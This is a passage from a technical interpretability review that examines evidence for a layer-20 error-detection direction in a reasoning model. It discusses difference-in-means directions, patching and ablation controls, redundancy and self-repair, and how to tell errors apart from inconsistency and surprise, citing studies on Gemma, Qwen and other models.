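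Averaging over several pairs brings part of the problem back. Suppose again that the output equals y, and that the activations differ by (2, 0) in pair A and (0, 2) in pair B. The average difference is (1, 1), so v is (1, 1)/√2.

| Pair | Difference | Effect of the whole-vector patch | Effect of the projection patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 1 |
| Average | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

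The projection patch recovers 100% of the average effect but gives the wrong effect for both pairs. It produces an effect in A, where patching the whole vector produces none, and reproduces only half of the effect in B.

There is a mathematical reason the averages agree. Let w be the gradient of the "Wait" logit with respect to the vector. If w is the same in every pair and the response is linear, the average increase in the logit is w · m for whole-vector patches and (w · v)(v · m) for projection patches. These are equal because m points along v, however much the differences vary from pair to pair.

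A real network is not linear, so the agreement will only be approximate. Across the sites that Tanyel and Ayvaz compared, excluding the task with two names, the difference in means produced 0.88 times the summed effect of the whole vector. Directions halfway between the difference in means and the average gradient produced 2.11 times the whole vector's effect, even though they were not trained. Both results support using a difference in means, which is much less likely to inflate an effect.

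The weekend study's high recovery is weaker evidence for a single feature than it appears, because a difference in means would often recover most of the average effect even if different errors changed the vector in different ways. The author lists whether the feature is one-dimensional as an open question. Comparing the projection patch with the whole-vector patch in each pair would help to answer it. If both patches raise the logit by 5 in one pair and by 2 in another, the direction captures the variation between errors as well as the average.

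### A backtracking direction from the base model

Ward and colleagues also computed their layer-10 backtracking direction as a difference in means. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B answer 300 prompts from ten categories, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the distilled model backtracked. They averaged the activations from shortly before those sentences and subtracted an overall average. Because they didn't use matched pairs, this direction may also include differences in topic, difficulty or position in the sentence.

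They computed the direction from the reasoning model's activations and again from those of its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the same texts. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, while random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have one within about 0.02 of zero. Some similarity is expected because the reasoning model started from the base model's weights and both models read the same texts.

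Steering with either direction made the reasoning model backtrack, with comparable strength, but neither direction had this effect on the base model. Reasoning training therefore seems to have added a mechanism that converts a representation already present in the base model into "Wait".

The direct path does not explain the effect of the base model's direction, which had no significant positive projection onto the output vectors of words such as "wait" and "but". Directions from later layers did point towards these words, but were less effective for steering. The weekend study's direction comes from layer 20 of 28, much later in its network. Its partial alignment with "Wait" would fit this pattern if the two models are similar in this respect.

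One could repeat the comparison by running the original Qwen model on the weekend study's pairs. If the Qwen model's direction also makes the reasoning model correct itself, the direction probably represents something more general than a learned cue to write "Wait". It might represent an error, or only text that does not fit its context.

Steering with the direction worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues think this result and the direction's poor performance as a probe suggest that the model combines several such signals. If so, strong steering along one direction could make up for the absence of the others, and a successful steering experiment would overstate how much that direction contributes in ordinary use.

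To rule out the effects of disturbance alone, they compared the direction with five other additions to the activations:

- the overall average activation;
- random Gaussian noise;
- a scaled copy of each activation itself;
- a direction from sentences that make deductions;
- a direction from sentences that set up the problem.

The backtracking direction increased "Wait" far more than any of these. Noise also increased it, but the resulting text appeared coherent to the researchers, so a general breakdown of the output does not explain the effect. They leave the cause open. A noisy activation may resemble one the model normally has when it is uncertain, but nobody has tested this.

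The researchers' measure of backtracking, which counted words such as "wait", also became less reliable as they steered harder. GPT-4o classified 63.4% of the sentences flagged by the word count as backtracking without steering, but only 47.7% at steering strength 12. After accounting for the sentences that the word count missed, a doubling of flagged sentences would mean only about 1.55 times as many sentences that GPT-4o classifies as backtracking. In their own reading, the researchers judged about 83% of the flagged sentences to be backtracking, and they found that GPT-4o sometimes mislabeled backtracking as something else, such as uncertainty.

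### Controls for a single direction

Most of these alternative explanations predict results that an experimenter can check with the same pairs and a few more runs.

| Control | Result that would count against the direction |
|---|---|
| Add random vectors of the same length, and directions from unrelated contrasts | "Wait" rises about as much |
| Swap the error and error-free labels in a random half of the pairs, then compute a new direction | The new direction recovers a similar share of the gap |
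| Compare the projection patch with the whole-vector patch in each pair | The two effects do not vary together |
| Patch everything except the projection on v | "Wait" still becomes much more likely in many pairs |
| Clamp the direction in both versions of each pair | d′ remains well above zero |
| Hold the direction high and ban self-correction tokens | The model no longer revises its work |

Tanyel and Ayvaz also recommend reporting the ratio of the direction's effect to the whole vector's effect, with a confidence interval. If the whole vector has no effect at a site, they advise against treating an effect from the direction as evidence that the network uses that site. As a further check, they hold the later attention patterns at their values from the unpatched run. In their experiments, this removed 58% of the total amount by which the trained directions' effects exceeded those of the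 whole-vector patches, so much of that excess came from changes in attention patterns. If the weekend study's direction acts mainly through MLPs, most of its effect should remain under this check.

An experimenter should also test whether the intervention creates activations that the model never produces on its own. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens with an example in which natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside. They found such shifts in real networks, even with patches along a mean difference that changed the behaviour as intended. A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but it can mislead the experimenter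 if it activates a pathway that the model does not normally use.

One measure of how unusual an activation is comes from *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, which score the answers of other models. It computes the Mahalanobis distance:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

Here a is the patched activation, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of ordinary activations. The distance accounts for activations varying more in some directions than in others. By default, the library flags any distance above 2.

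That threshold makes sense for a single number but not for a residual-stream vector. If activations follow a normal distribution in n dimensions, their typical distance is about √n. The weekend study's model has 3,584 dimensions, so an ordinary activation would have a distance of about 60, and the library's default would flag almost everything. The experimenter can instead measure the distances of ordinary activations not used to estimate μ and Σ, and flag a patched activation only if it lies beyond, say, 99% of them. For clamping, the experimenter should make this comparison separately for full stops and mid-sentence tokens, because a projection that is typical at the end of a sentence may be very unusual within one.

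## Testing whether the located site is necessary

A site with a high recovery percentage may be only one of several that can lead the model to output "Wait". To test whether the site is necessary, an experimenter ablates it, removing the information there while the model processes an error trace, and checks whether self-correction fails.

Later layers need a vector to read, so the experimenter must replace the removed state with something. Suppose the state is (10, 1) when the model judges a step right and (10, −1) when it judges the step wrong. Zero ablation inserts (0, 0), which also removes the 10 and may disrupt computations unrelated to the judgement. Mean ablation inserts the average state. If both judgements are equally common, the average is (10, 0), which removes only the judgement. But if the model judged 90% of the averaged steps right, the average is (10, 0.8), which biases the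 model towards judging every step right. Resample ablation inserts the state from another input, so the replacement is a state the model actually produces, but the result depends on which input is drawn.

### Gemma 3 27B judging its own trivia answers

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* tests whether an error signal is both sufficient and necessary in Gemma 3 27B, an instruction-tuned model with 62 layers. The model answers a trivia question from memory in a few words and then judges its answer, without a chain of thought. The researchers hypothesize that reasoning models have learned to act on the same signal partway through a reasoning trace.

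The judging prompt gives the question, the model's answer and a newline, and only then asks whether the answer is correct (Y or N). Gemma answered 75.5% of 7,227 questions correctly. It judged 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones to be correct, a d′ of 1.67. When the researchers supplied wrong answers, d′ ranged from 2.57 for plausible ones to 5.08 for unrelated ones, so the judgement seems to depend on how badly an answer fits the question.

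Gemma appears to compute its verdict before the prompt requests one. A probe was trained on the layer-30 state at the newline, which comes before the request and so cannot depend on it. Among wrong answers, the probe separated those the model would reject from those it would endorse with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the model's stated confidence and answer probability combined. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of the later verdict but only 0.46 with whether the answer was right, so it mostly reflects the model's coming verdict, even when that verdict is wrong. Among the wrong answers that the model went on to change, a similar probe weakly predicted which changes would succeed (0.614), while the model's overt signals did no better than chance.

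### Restoring one state at a time

For the patching experiment, the researchers blanked the answers to 1,000 questions by replacing their token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) with averages from other trials. The model could then no longer tell right answers from wrong ones, and d′ fell from 1.17 to 0.09. They then copied one state at a time from the intact run into the blanked one. Restoring the newline's state at layer 30 brought d′ back to 0.89, which by the usual formula is a recovery of (0.89 − 0.09) / (1.17 − 0.09), or 74%.

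| Restored position | Best layer | d′ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 15 | 1.23 | 106% |
| Newline after the answer | 30 | 0.89 | 74% |
| Last token of the prompt | 35 | 1.25 | 107% |
| One token after the newline | None | About 0.09 | About 0% |
| Nine tokens after the newline | None | About 0.09 | About 0% |

The paper rounds the first recovery to about 100%. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of d′ is probably around 0.1, so the small excess over 100% may well be noise.

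The percentages for the three successful positions add up to 287%, so they cannot be shares of a single effect. The order of the layers suggests a relay, where the newline reads from the answer and the last token of the prompt reads from the newline. But the last token could also read directly from the answer, with the newline holding a spare copy. Restoring the newline would help in either case.

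A probe could also read the verdict at the two positions after the newline, but restoring them recovered nothing at any layer, so the model apparently didn't use the information there.

Patching does not establish what the restored states represent. Blanking the answer removes both its identity and any judgement about it, so restoring the last answer token at layer 15 may only restore the answer's identity. The newline is more likely to hold a judgement because it is not part of the answer and the probe can decode a verdict there. But it could also carry a copy of the answer for later layers to check, and the layer sweep of a reasoning trace has the same ambiguity.

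### Removing states singly and together

To test necessity, the researchers left the answer intact and replaced the state at one position and layer with its average over 200 other trials. These included 50 trials for each combination of a right or wrong answer and a verdict of Y or N. The balance matters because Gemma answers Y so often that an ordinary average would have been skewed towards Y.

Without ablation, d′ was 1.20 in these runs. Ablating the newline alone changed it by at most 0.062 at any layer, although restoring the newline had recovered 74%. Ablating the last token of the answer as well gave a different result.

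| State replaced by its average | d′ at layer 27 | d′ at layer 28 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Newline only | Within 0.07 of 1.20 | Within 0.07 of 1.20 |
| Last answer token only | 0.82 | 1.05 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.58 |

At layer 27, ablating the last answer token causes a drop of 0.38, and ablating the newline causes a drop of at most 0.06. If the two contributions were independent, ablating both would cause a drop of no more than about 0.44, but the drop is 0.89. The newline matters much more once the last answer token is ablated. This pattern indicates redundancy, since either state can at least partly make up for the loss of the other.

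The researchers conclude that both positions carry the evaluative signal. However, each ablation affected only one layer, so later layers might also rebuild the newline's state. If an experimenter overwrites the newline at layer 27, attention heads in layer 28 can copy the information back from the answer. Ablating both positions removes any spare copy and also blocks this repair, so the joint result fits both explanations. Ablating the newline at every layer from 25 upward would help distinguish them, because it would overwrite any rebuilt state.

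Whether a site is necessary also depends on the layer. Ablating the last answer token reduced d′ to −0.21 at layer 22, slightly worse than guessing, but had no harmful effect by layer 30. Ablating the last token of the prompt had no effect in the early and middle layers but reduced d′ to 0 at layers 40 to 60. At layer 30, where restoring the newline worked best, even ablating both the newline and the last answer token no longer did extra damage, presumably because other positions already held the information they had provided. In the blanked run, those other positions held nothing useful, so the later layers still depended on the restored newline.

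### The replication in Qwen 2.5 7B

The researchers repeated the experiments on Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers and the same width as the reasoning model in the weekend study. Blanking the answer reduced d′ less here, from 1.44 to 0.83. They attribute the remaining 0.83 to the question, which stays intact and indicates how likely the model is to be wrong.

The same three positions restored error detection. Patching the last answer token at layer 10 gave a d′ of 1.19 (59% recovery), patching the newline at layer 15 gave 1.25 (69%), and patching the last token of the prompt at layer 19 gave 1.45 (102%). These percentages are less precise than Gemma's because the two runs differ by only 0.61 in d′, so a difference of 0.1 changes the recovery by 16 points.

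Ablating the newline alone again changed d′ by at most 0.14. At layer 15, d′ was 0.93 with the last answer token ablated and 0.45 with both tokens ablated. Ablating both lowered d′ by 0.99, which again exceeded the sum of the separate reductions (at most 0.65).

The peak at layer 19 is close to the weekend study's layer 20, which makes the reasoning result more plausible but doesn't confirm it. In both cases, the state at the last position of the prompt contained most of what the model needed about two-thirds of the way through the layers. However, the models had different training and did different tasks, and recovery at a final position has to approach 100% at some depth.

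### What redundancy does to the word "localised"

Patching would support the claim that the newline is where Gemma detects errors, and ablation would seem to refute it. Both results are correct. Patching shows that the newline holds enough information to restore most of the model's judgement, while ablation shows that the model can judge just as well without it.

A claim of location should therefore state whether the experimenter has shown sufficiency or necessity. Saying that the state at one position and layer is sufficient leaves room for other sufficient sites, whereas saying that the model detects errors there suggests that there are no others, which requires ablation to show. In a redundant network, several sites may be necessary only as a set, so that error detection fails only when all of them are ablated, and an experimenter may not think to ablate them together.

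Even if a sufficient site is redundant, one can still monitor it or use it to change the model's behaviour. But suppressing the signal there may not stop the model from detecting its errors.

### Compensation by other components

Even a component with no spare copy can look unimportant under ablation, because later components may compensate for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They measured how much each layer contributed directly to the logit of the most likely token, then ablated one attention layer and measured the others again. When they ablated attention layer 18, for example, layer 20 contributed substantially more. Late MLPs, which had been lowering the same token's logit, lowered it less. These changes only partly compensated for the ablated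 layer.

Dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, makes backups useful, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation even in a model trained without it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of the effect to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, a small model, they ablated an attention head just before the last MLP. The neuron that compensated most had usually been counteracting the head's output, and it did so less after the ablation.

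In a hypothetical example, a head adds 3 to a logit, and a later neuron always subtracts a third of whatever the head adds. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's −1, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3 and the head appears less important than it was.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing in such a case reacts to damage, because the neuron follows the same rule before and after the ablation. They tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. They varied the strength of a component's signal, λ, rather than deleting the component. λ ran from 1 (intact) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the value from the opposite statement). Within this range, a later unit's contribution was nearly linear in λ, own + γλ, where γ is the unit's fixed response to the signal. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a γ reliably different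 from zero, and 52 of these worked against the component. The evidence comes from a single task with a one-word answer, so it may not describe compensation in longer reasoning.

The λ scale also shows why ordinary ablations can be hard to compare. Suppose a component's activation is 6 for a true statement and 4 for its false partner, so that 6 corresponds to λ = 1, 4 to λ = −1, and the midpoint of 5 to λ = 0. Zero ablation then corresponds to λ = −5, far beyond the partner's value, while replacing the activation with a dataset average of 5.5 gives λ = 0.5 and leaves half the signal in place. A mean ablation that is neutral on average can therefore remove too much from one example and too little from another. Matched reasoning traces avoid this problem because the experimenter can use the midpoint of each pair.

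In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) search for backups by ablating the known components, then ablating each remaining one in turn and measuring how much more damage this does than in the intact model. In GPT-2 small, on the John-and-Mary sentences, ablating the three main name-copying heads lowered the 2.57 margin between the two names by only 0.28. Ablating them together with eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the individual effects would suggest. The method ranked the backups above other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best ranking based on the intact model alone.

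Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues studied the same task and found that the seven heads that fit their rule were already responding to the main heads in the intact model. The two groups disagree about when compensation begins, but on either account, a small effect from a single ablation is weak evidence that a component does not matter.

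### The best site to trace and the best site to change

Researchers often check a location by intervening there, assuming that the best place to change information is where the model holds it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this assumption on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For each fact, they added noise to the subject of a prompt, then restored the intact MLP states around each layer and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They then used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer, to replace the fact with a false one, and recorded how well the edit worked at different layers.

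The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success. The patching result for each fact and layer explained 1.6% by itself, and added only 0.1% to what the choice of layer explained. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, facts with a stronger patching effect were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13).

Editing success averaged over 96% at every tested layer except the last. A successful edit at one layer is poor evidence that the model stored the fact there, because the same edit would have worked at almost any other layer. Hase and colleagues found a clearer relation between patching results and editing success when they changed the editing task to resemble the patching test, with a noised subject and the right answer as the target. Even then, the choice of layer predicted editing success much better than the patching results did.

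Later studies had mixed results. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced one fact about the Eiffel Tower to layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studied models that fill in masked text instead of writing from left to right, the correlation between the patching and editing curves was 0.98 in one model but 0.33 in another. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections to retrain AI agents. In a Qwen model, training only the layers that patching had identified performed nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning, with 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million. The paper's two rules for predicting which other models would benefit both failed.

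These studies mostly changed weights, whereas the layer-20 experiments changed activations. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) found a similar gap for activations. They studied step-by-step mathematics in which a model mistakenly writes a plus for a minus or the reverse. In all five models, the preference for the wrong sign usually peaked in the last quarter of the network. Subtracting a "minus" direction at the layers responsible changed 4% to 93% of the wrongly written minus signs, depending on the model and task. Phi-4 had the most consistent location but was the hardest to change.

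Ablation helps explain why. Removing the direction from any one layer had almost no effect, except at the last layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Removing it from five layers at once lowered that model's preference for the wrong sign by 4.25 logits on determinants, more than any of 40 random sets of five layers. In Phi-4, replacing the outputs of the 15 most important layers with their averages lowered the preference by only 1.34, compared with its typical size of 17.8. Agarwal and colleagues studied how a model writes an error, which may differ from how it detects one, but their results show that a model can spread a single-token decision over many layers even when a layer-by-layer measurement peaks sharply.

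The response to a weak intervention may predict the effect of stronger ones better than localization does. In *Predictive Memory Localization* (2026), that response was the main predictor, and the location result added little.

### Ablations that the layer-20 claim still lacks

The patching in the weekend study *finding an error detection feature in deepseek r1* tested only whether layer 20 is sufficient. The study came closest to testing necessity when it held the direction at a low value, but the evidence from that consists of individual examples.

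The existing pairs would support a much fuller test. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of how models choose the language they write in, ablates a direction by clamping it to its average value. With matched traces, the same method can use the midpoint of each pair instead of the average. If the projection is 7 in the error trace and 2 in the error-free one, both become 4.5, and the direction no longer distinguishes them. The table lists the ablations that seem most informative.

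| Ablation | Result if the model needs the site | Result if it has other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the full stop's layer-20 state from the error-free trace into the error trace | "Wait" becomes about as unlikely as in the error-free trace | "Wait" stays fairly likely |
| Set the direction to the pair's midpoint at layer 20 in both traces | d′ falls to nearly zero | d′ stays well above zero |
| Do the same at the altered number, at the full stop, and at both | One position alone accounts for the full loss | Only ablating both does serious damage |
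| Remove the corresponding direction at each of layers 16 to 24 together | Little more damage than at layer 20 alone | Much more damage than at layer 20 alone |
| Remove the direction, then ablate each other site in turn | No other site becomes more important | Some sites matter more than in the intact model |

The first of these would probably leave some of the push towards "Wait", because the later heads would still read the altered number. Those heads accounted for the rest of the gap in the weekend study's sweep.

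Each ablation needs a control that disturbs the model equally. Removing the projection on a random direction is too weak, because in 3,584 dimensions the two traces hardly differ along such a direction. A better control moves the activation as far as the ablation does, but along a random direction. When the ablation covers a group of layers, the control is to ablate random groups of the same size. It also helps to check, as with patching, whether the model still corrects the wrong number.

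## Telling errors from inconsistencies and surprising tokens

When an experimenter changes 408 to 418, the new number is wrong. It also clashes with the products just before it, and the model considered it unlikely. All of the weekend study's pairs contain an edit like this, so a direction computed from them could track any of these properties:

- On the error reading, the direction is active when a step is wrong.
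- On the inconsistency reading, it is active when a step conflicts with other text, whichever of the two is right.
- On the surprise reading, it is active after a token to which the model gave a low probability, whether or not the token is right.

Interventions cannot show which interpretation is correct. Steering along Tsui's direction changed how often models corrected their mistakes, but that direction cannot represent the error itself, because it separates errors in the model's own answer from the same errors in the user's message.

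### The rise on the altered number

The weekend study plotted the projection token by token for one pair. The projection was already much higher in the error trace at the altered number, and the gap shrank over the text that followed. The feature therefore activates before a new step starts, but all three readings predict this pattern. Once the model has read 418, it can reject the total, and the total already conflicts with 340 and 68. The number is also the only improbable token in the passage. The words after it are correct, consistent with the text and about as predictable as usual, so the fading signal also fits each reading.

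A common measure of surprise is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave the token before reading it. Suppose the model splits numbers into digits and, after the 4, gives 0 a probability of 0.97 and 1 a probability of 0.001. The surprise is then 0.03 for the right digit and 6.9 for the wrong one. The model can compute something like this internally. It forms its prediction at the position of the 4, and an attention head can copy that prediction to the next position for comparison with the actual digit.

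Surprise and error overlap because the model assigns 418 a low probability partly by working out the sum. A surprise signal would therefore catch many arithmetic mistakes, and would fail as an error detector only when a wrong token is probable or a correct one is improbable. This sometimes happens. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared final answers from the same models with reasoning on and off. A higher log-probability could predict a correct answer with reasoning off but a wrong one with it on. Individual reasoning steps may behave differently.

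### How four small models check a sum

The best evidence for the inconsistency reading comes from *The Validation Gap*, which studied four instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model read a short word problem with a worked solution and completed a sentence such as "The above reasoning is" with "valid" or "invalid". The researchers built the problems from eight templates, each adding two single-digit numbers to get a two-digit total. A correct solution might state that 5 + 8 = 13 and conclude that Jane has 13 apples. They put an error either in the sum (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 13) or in the final answer (5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 16).

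To find the components responsible, they used edge attribution patching. An edge is a connection through which one component's output enters a later component's input. Like the latent attribution patching of Troitskii and colleagues, the method uses a gradient to estimate all the effects together:

1. Run the model on the solution with an error and save every component's output.
2. Do the same for the error-free solution, and compute the gradient of the output measure with respect to each component's input. The measure here is the logit difference between "invalid" and "valid".
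3. Score each edge by |(z_error − z_error-free) · gradient|, where z is the activation that the edge carries.
4. Keep the 100 highest-scoring edges and add 20 at a time until they reproduce 99–101% of the full model's logit difference.

For example, if an edge carries (3, 1) in the faulty solution and (1, 1) in the correct one, and the gradient is (0.4, 0.2), the edge's score is 2 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. The estimate is again linear and can miss backup components. The researchers warn that their circuits may be incomplete.

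Depending on the model and template, 100 to 900 edges were enough, less than 0.1% of the total. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the researchers then looked for edges that recurred across templates and kept 245 for errors in the sum and 53 for errors in the final answer. Of these, 49 were in both sets, and those 49 alone reproduced about 80% of the logit difference for either type of error. This overlap suggests that the model only compares the two written totals, since it could use the same components to detect both errors that way. If it recalculated 5 + 8, it would have to treat the two errors differently.

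The attention heads in the circuit support the second explanation. One head in layer 12 links each digit of the final answer to the corresponding digit of the sum when the two match. With 13 and 16, it links the first digits but not the second. With 16 and 16, it links both, just as it does in a correct solution. The researchers call such heads consistency heads. They also found heads that attend strongly to digits that differ.

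If a model relies on these heads, it should miss an error that appears in both the equation and the answer, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the model judged both the faulty and the correct solution accurately.

| Model | Error in the sum | Error in the final answer | Same error in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% | 12.4% |
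| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 89.5% | 89.4% | 41.0% |

Because a pair counts as correct only if both judgements are right, Qwen-2.5-1.5B may have rejected somewhat more than 12.39% of the repeated errors, but it still had a strong bias towards calling them valid. The mathematical version of the model did even worse, although it had been nearly perfect when the numbers didn't match.

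All the models gave the right total every time they had to complete an equation such as "5 + 8 =". The 6 in "5 + 8 = 16" must therefore have been an unlikely token, but they usually accepted the solution anyway. So in these models, neither the error nor the low probability of the wrong digit determines the verdict.

The researchers tested the consistency heads by patching. They ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with the repeated error, but replaced the attention patterns of six heads with those from solutions in which only the sum was wrong. Detection improved substantially, and it also improved in the other three models. Six randomly chosen heads served as a control. However, the researchers multiplied the inserted patterns by 3.1, beyond their natural strength. The patch also gives the model evidence of a mismatch that isn't in the text. The experiment shows that these heads can control the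 verdict, but the same patch would presumably make the model reject some correct solutions.

### Checking before the sum is ready

*The Validation Gap* also explains why a model that can add does not use this ability to check. The researchers found most edges of the circuit that computes the sum in the higher layers, above the consistency heads. They then trained probes to read the right total from the residual stream while the model processed a wrong one. In the 28-layer Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers.

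The order matters because an attention head can use only the output of earlier layers, even when it attends to previous tokens. If the correct total first appears in layer 22, a head in layer 12 can't compare it with the 16 in the text, even many tokens later.

To test this explanation, the researchers gave the early heads the missing information by adding the layer-22 state at the first digit of the written sum to layer 1 at the second digit. The model predicts the second digit at the first digit's position, so the copied state should contain the correct second digit, 3, which the early heads can then compare with the written 6. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by about 81%, probably meaning percentage points, from about 12% to 93%. Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the sum did not fall markedly, so the intervention did not simply disrupt the existing check. Similar interventions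 greatly improved accuracy in two of the other models but only modestly in Llama.

The explanation does not fit all four models equally well. Phi-3-Mini caught more repeated errors than the other three models and Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B caught the fewest, yet these were the only two whose middle layers already contained some readable information about the correct total. Having the total available early may therefore help a model catch these errors, but only if the model uses it.

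None of the four is a reasoning model. They judged a finished solution in one word, without a chain of thought, and the sums involved only two single-digit numbers. A reasoning model can get around the order of the layers by writing out the calculation again. The new digits enter at the first layer, so heads in every layer can read them. This could be one reason a written recheck after "Wait" works so well.

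The weekend study computed its direction at layer 20 of 28. The state there could contain the result of comparing digits in the middle layers or of checking the number against a newly computed total. The study's existing pairs could help distinguish these possibilities. In some traces, the original number appears earlier in the text, so comparing digits is enough to expose the change. In others, such as when a total is stated for the first time, the model has to calculate. If the projection rises only when the number has appeared before, the direction probably tracks inconsistency.

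### Three heads and a known target

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied a model that reasons in writing. They trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on CountDown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 20, 14 and 40 can reach 28 with 40 × 14 / 20. The trained model tries one combination after another and marks each as "(not 28)" or "(this works)", so the researchers knew exactly where every verdict would appear.

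The target is in the prompt, so the model can check an attempt by comparing two written numbers. The researchers identified 33 of the model's 576 attention heads that gave at least 10% of their attention to the target when an attempt was correct. Most of these heads were in the first half of the network. In the second half, the researchers found MLP units whose outputs promote words such as "success". They then ranked the 33 heads by how strongly each head's weights would activate these units, and disabled heads in that order.

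Disabling just three heads, all in layer 17, made the model fail to recognise a correct solution nearly every time in 300 puzzles it had previously solved. It marked the solution as wrong and kept searching. The control disabled three randomly chosen heads and was repeated with five different draws. Other ways of ranking the heads produced different small sets that also stopped verification when disabled, so the three heads are a critical part of the mechanism but not all of it.

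Disabling the heads made the model reject correct attempts, whereas disabling an error detector should make a model miss mistakes. This suggests that the heads carry evidence of a match and that the model treats an attempt as failed unless it finds that evidence. Every test puzzle included a correct solution, so the experiment does not show whether the model would also start accepting wrong attempts.

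The result was much less localised in a general reasoning model. Lee and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B five worked example puzzles so that it would use the same format. They had to disable 351 of its 1,920 heads, and even then the model usually recovered. It first marked a correct solution as wrong, but then wrote "Wait", repeated the calculation and accepted it. They interpret this as a sign of a larger verification circuit. Another possible explanation is that the heads were working again during the recheck, since the procedure disables them only when the model is about to give a verdict in the fixed format.

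Both studies found components that compare two numbers already in the text. Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification and distinguish it from checks that require the model's general knowledge, which they did not test. Detecting the altered total in the 17 × 24 example may require such knowledge, since 408 does not appear earlier in the trace.

### Four kinds of step

The three interpretations predict different results if the experimenter varies correctness, consistency and surprise separately. The examples below continue the multiplication of 17 by 24. In each, the experimenter measures the projection at the bold number and at the full stop after it.

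| Kind of step | Example | Error | Inconsistency | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and inconsistent | 17 × 4 = 68, so the second part is **58**. | High | High | High |
| Wrong but consistent | 17 × 4 = 58, so the second part is **58**. | High | Low | Low |
| Right but surprising | Split 24 into **19** and 5. | Low | Low | High |
| Ordinary | 17 × 4 = 68, so the second part is **68**. | Low | Low | Low |

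The weekend study's pairs compare only the first and last rows, where the readings agree. The middle rows distinguish them.

Wrong but consistent steps also occur in ordinary reasoning. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) describes a chain of thought that gives the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29, when it is 1. The chain then gives three more wrong remainders and uses them in later products. Its final answer agrees with these steps, so a consistency check finds no error.

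In the second row, an error detector might respond to the first 58 but stop responding by the second, as the fading in the weekend study's plot suggests. A low value at the repetition would then wrongly count against the error reading. Mistakes to which the model assigned high probability avoid this problem because they are unsurprising when they first appear. The experimenter should take them from problems that the model solves in other attempts, since no internal check can flag an error if the model has no access to the right value.

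Another useful test case is a correct step that contradicts an earlier mistake, such as "17 × 4 = 58, so the second part is 68." A feature that tracks errors should have a low value at 68, while one that tracks inconsistencies should have a high value. A high value could also reflect surprise, because the model may well have expected 58 again.

The results may fall between high and low, because a difference in means can blend several features. Suppose error, inconsistency and surprise have perpendicular directions, and an altered number has a strength of 1 on each. The average difference is (1, 1, 1), so v is (1, 1, 1)/√3. The projection onto v is 1.73 for the altered number and 0.58 for a step that is only wrong or only surprising. If both middle rows give about a third of the value in the first row, the experimenter should compute a separate direction for each property, using pairs that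 differ only in that property.

With enough steps of varied kinds, a regression can estimate the contributions together:

projection = a + b₁ × error + b₂ × inconsistency + b₃ × surprise

Here error and inconsistency are 0 or 1, and surprise is −ln p. We can interpret the feature as detecting errors only if b₁ stays clearly above zero when the equation includes the other two terms.

Probe studies have included some of the necessary controls. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used the first few tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether it would reach the right answer. After eight tokens, a predictor based on text length and the model's uncertainty about the next token had an AUROC of 0.59, more than 0.21 below a probe's. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a classifier given only surface features of the text also reached 0.59,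 while a probe reached 0.79 from the first reasoning step. So these probes detect something beyond visible cues and general uncertainty. But they predict whether a whole solution will be correct, which may depend on how hard the problem is, and uncertainty before a token is different from surprise at the token that follows.

Probes can score even higher on planted errors, but those scores aren't necessarily more informative. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that probes found planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 in five models. A near-perfect score is easier to reach when the probe can use signals of wrongness, inconsistency and improbability together.

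### Precision when errors are rare

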